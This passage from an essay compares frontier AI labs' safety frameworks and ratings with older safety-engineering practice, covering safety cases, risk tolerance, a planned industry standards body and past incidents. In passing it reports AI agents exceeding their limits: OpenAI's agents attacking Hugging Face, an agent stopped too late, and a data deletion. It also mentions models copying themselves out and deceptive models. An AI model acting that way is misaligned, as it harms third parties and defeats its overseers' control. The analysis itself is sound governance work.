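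A bigger problem is that the grades measured what companies wrote rather than what they did. xAI promised to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card. A company with the median score could triple it by copying its competitors' best sentences, without changing its practices. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face even though the company had the second-best score. However, companies with weaker models have fewer opportunities to cause such an incident.

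SaferAI's earlier ratings used a different method and had similar results. The first edition, in 2024, covered all of each company's public documents, and *towards quantitative ai risk management* reports that every company was far from "strong" risk management, which requires a grade above 4 out of 5.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more topics, including military use and whistleblower protection. Seven specialists in machine learning and AI governance graded nine companies on 37 indicators, and each reviewer decided how to weight the indicators. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. For safety frameworks alone, the grades ranged from B− for Anthropic to F. Although the reviewers reached their own grades, the framework grades support SaferAI's findings less than they seem to, because the institute took its framework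 criteria and some of its evidence from SaferAI.

### How long the laboratories took

The table below compares when older industries standardized four practices with when a frontier laboratory first required them.

| Practice | Older industries | Frontier laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic hazard identification | 1969, in the American military standard MIL-STD-882 | No published framework requires it |
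| Safety case | 1965 in British nuclear power; 1992 by law on British oil platforms | 2025 at Google DeepMind, for releasing certain models; 2026 at OpenAI, for some training |
| Stated risk tolerance | 1982 in American aviation; 2001 in HSE's guidance | None with a probability; xAI and OpenAI give only a size of harm |
| Independent assessment | 1992, when British oil platforms needed the regulator's acceptance | Partly: by 2025 Anthropic promised outside checks of its procedures, and in 2026 outside reviews of its reasoning |

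Measuring the delay in decades exaggerates it, since nobody could have written a safety case for a frontier model in 1992. It is fairer to count from September 2023, when, according to METR, a company piloted the first frontier safety policy. Google DeepMind required safety cases within about two years. After three years, no laboratory has published a numerical risk tolerance or a systematic procedure for finding hazards.

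Carmakers also took three years to turn the first version of SOTIF into a full standard, so this pace is not unusually slow. But a laboratory can write down its own risk tolerance without waiting for a committee, and several generations of models have come out in those three years.

### Words that changed their meaning

Khlaaf complained about "safety" and "red teaming", but other borrowed terms have also changed meaning, even in SaferAI's criteria. To a nuclear engineer, containment is the structure that keeps radioactive material inside the plant. SaferAI uses "containment measures" to mean the information security that prevents someone from stealing a model, or the model from copying itself to outside systems. It also applies "assurance", which engineers use to mean evidence of safety, to measures against loss of control.

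The change matters most for "risk tolerance". Meta got the highest mark for a qualitative tolerance, 75 percent, because it lists "catastrophic outcomes we must strive to prevent", such as widespread economic damage from fraud. An engineer would call these losses rather than tolerances, because the list doesn't include how often Meta is willing to let each one happen.

There is no documented case of a laboratory making a bad decision because two people understood a word differently. Differing definitions probably waste time, since engineers who move to a laboratory have to learn new meanings for terms they already use, but the effect on safety is unknown.

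A practice can also keep its name and lose some of its content. Google DeepMind wrote in one version of its framework that it would update its safety cases through red-teaming and revised threat models, but in the next version it wrote that they "may be updated if deemed necessary". In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic promised that outsiders would review its compliance about once a year, but they would check only whether it had followed its procedures. Haddon-Cave had found the same weakness in audits of military aircraft. Anthropic has since improved on this by also inviting outsiders to criticize its reasoning.

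### A standards body without a regulator

Frontier AI has few standards that experts agree on and few people qualified to check compliance, whereas older industries could rely on both. In 2023, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic founded the Frontier Model Forum and promised to support industry standards (Google, *Frontier Model Forum*). In September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a new standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

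The three companies tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, which relied on unnamed sources, they hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would set qualifications for independent auditors, write guidelines for reporting incidents and support outside groups that test models before release. It would also define how the companies' voluntary commitments should work in practice, according to Asianet Newsable's summary of the report, *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. Its planners disagree about whether it should test models itself. Some think the government's testing center, CAISI, lacks the resources to test them thoroughly.

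The companies modeled the plan on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that nobody has set out what enforcement powers the new body would have. FINRA answers to the federal Securities and Exchange Commission, but the new body would have no government oversight. The companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not get enough support inside the Trump administration.

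Two months earlier, the heads of the three companies had proposed different institutions, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted an agency like the FAA that could block a release immediately. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted a body like FINRA under federal oversight, and Altman wanted an international forum like the IAEA. The current plan most resembles Hassabis's proposal without the federal oversight, so it has the older industries' standards and auditors but not their regulators.

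The reported candidates to lead the new body come from politics, investment and AI research, and none is known for work in safety engineering. Paul Christiano, a possible scientific adviser, co-wrote the 2016 agenda that left out hazard analysis and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. If the new body starts from the companies' frameworks, it may make their gaps part of the industry standard. It could avoid this by recruiting engineers who have written standards such as UL 4600.

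In November 2026, California proposed independent monitors for AI laboratories (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*), so it may not leave the matter to the companies.

### What starting afresh gained

A laboratory that adopted the existing standards in 2023 would have found large gaps in them. Even for cars, ISO extended its safety standards to AI components only in December 2024. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* still found no clear methods for defining acceptable levels of risk or for linking a model's capabilities to those levels.

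The critics might also have given poor advice about the dangers that worried the laboratories most. Kroll and colleagues consider extinction risk a distraction, and Khlaaf excludes alignment from safety. A manager who asked one of them in 2023 how to handle a deceptive model might have been told that this was the wrong question. The few safety engineers who write about AI may not be typical, so it is unclear how many others share these views.

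Borrowing hastily could also have produced paper safety, as happened with the Nimrod. A laboratory that had to produce a safety case within weeks would probably have hired consultants to write it, and its managers might then have believed they had dealt with the danger.

The laboratories' main achievement is their tests for dangerous capabilities, which earned them some of their best marks from SaferAI. OpenAI got 90 percent for explaining how it draws out a model's full abilities. Anthropic got 100 percent for specifying how often it retests, both by elapsed time and by added computing power. Airlines also inspect their aircraft regularly, but AI models, unlike aircraft, can gain new abilities between tests.

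The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown software flaws in almost every major operating system and browser. It adds that companies judged such capabilities too consequential to release without strong restrictions. An STPA study of Anthropic's controls would not have revealed that the model could find such flaws.

This is a good reason to invent new tests, but not to neglect governance. A company that tests capabilities can still appoint an internal auditor, which would cost it a few salaries. Seven of the 12 companies, including OpenAI and Meta, scored zero on internal audit.

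### Would earlier borrowing have prevented an incident?

To prove this, a critic must show that an older method would have exposed the weakness in time and that the company would have fixed it. The best evidence would come from a blind trial. Researchers would give analysts an AI system's documents from before an incident the analysts had not heard of. One group would use STPA and another the laboratory's usual threat modeling, and the researchers would count the causes each group found. Everyone in the field knows about the Hugging Face attack, so the trial would need less famous cases, and only the laboratories have enough of those. No laboratory has published such a trial.

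The nearest substitute is a June 2026 analysis in which Carlucci and colleagues warned that a laboratory's safety team might stop an agent too late. OpenAI stopped one too late on September 20, and made the stop automatic only afterward. An STPA study a year earlier could have led OpenAI to make that change sooner.

However, the warning was not very specific. "Stopped too late" belongs in almost any STPA table, including the one for the booking company. Carlucci and colleagues' model also had only three controllers and one agent, so analysts using it probably would not have foreseen hundreds of agents working together.

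The PocketOS deletion is the clearest preventable incident, since anyone who had looked for common-cause failures would probably have noticed where the backups were. But a small software company and its cloud provider had set up that system, and AI companies did not write their frontier safety frameworks to cover systems like it. The case shows that basic engineering would have helped a customer, but it is not evidence that Anthropic would have prevented the loss by borrowing from system safety earlier.
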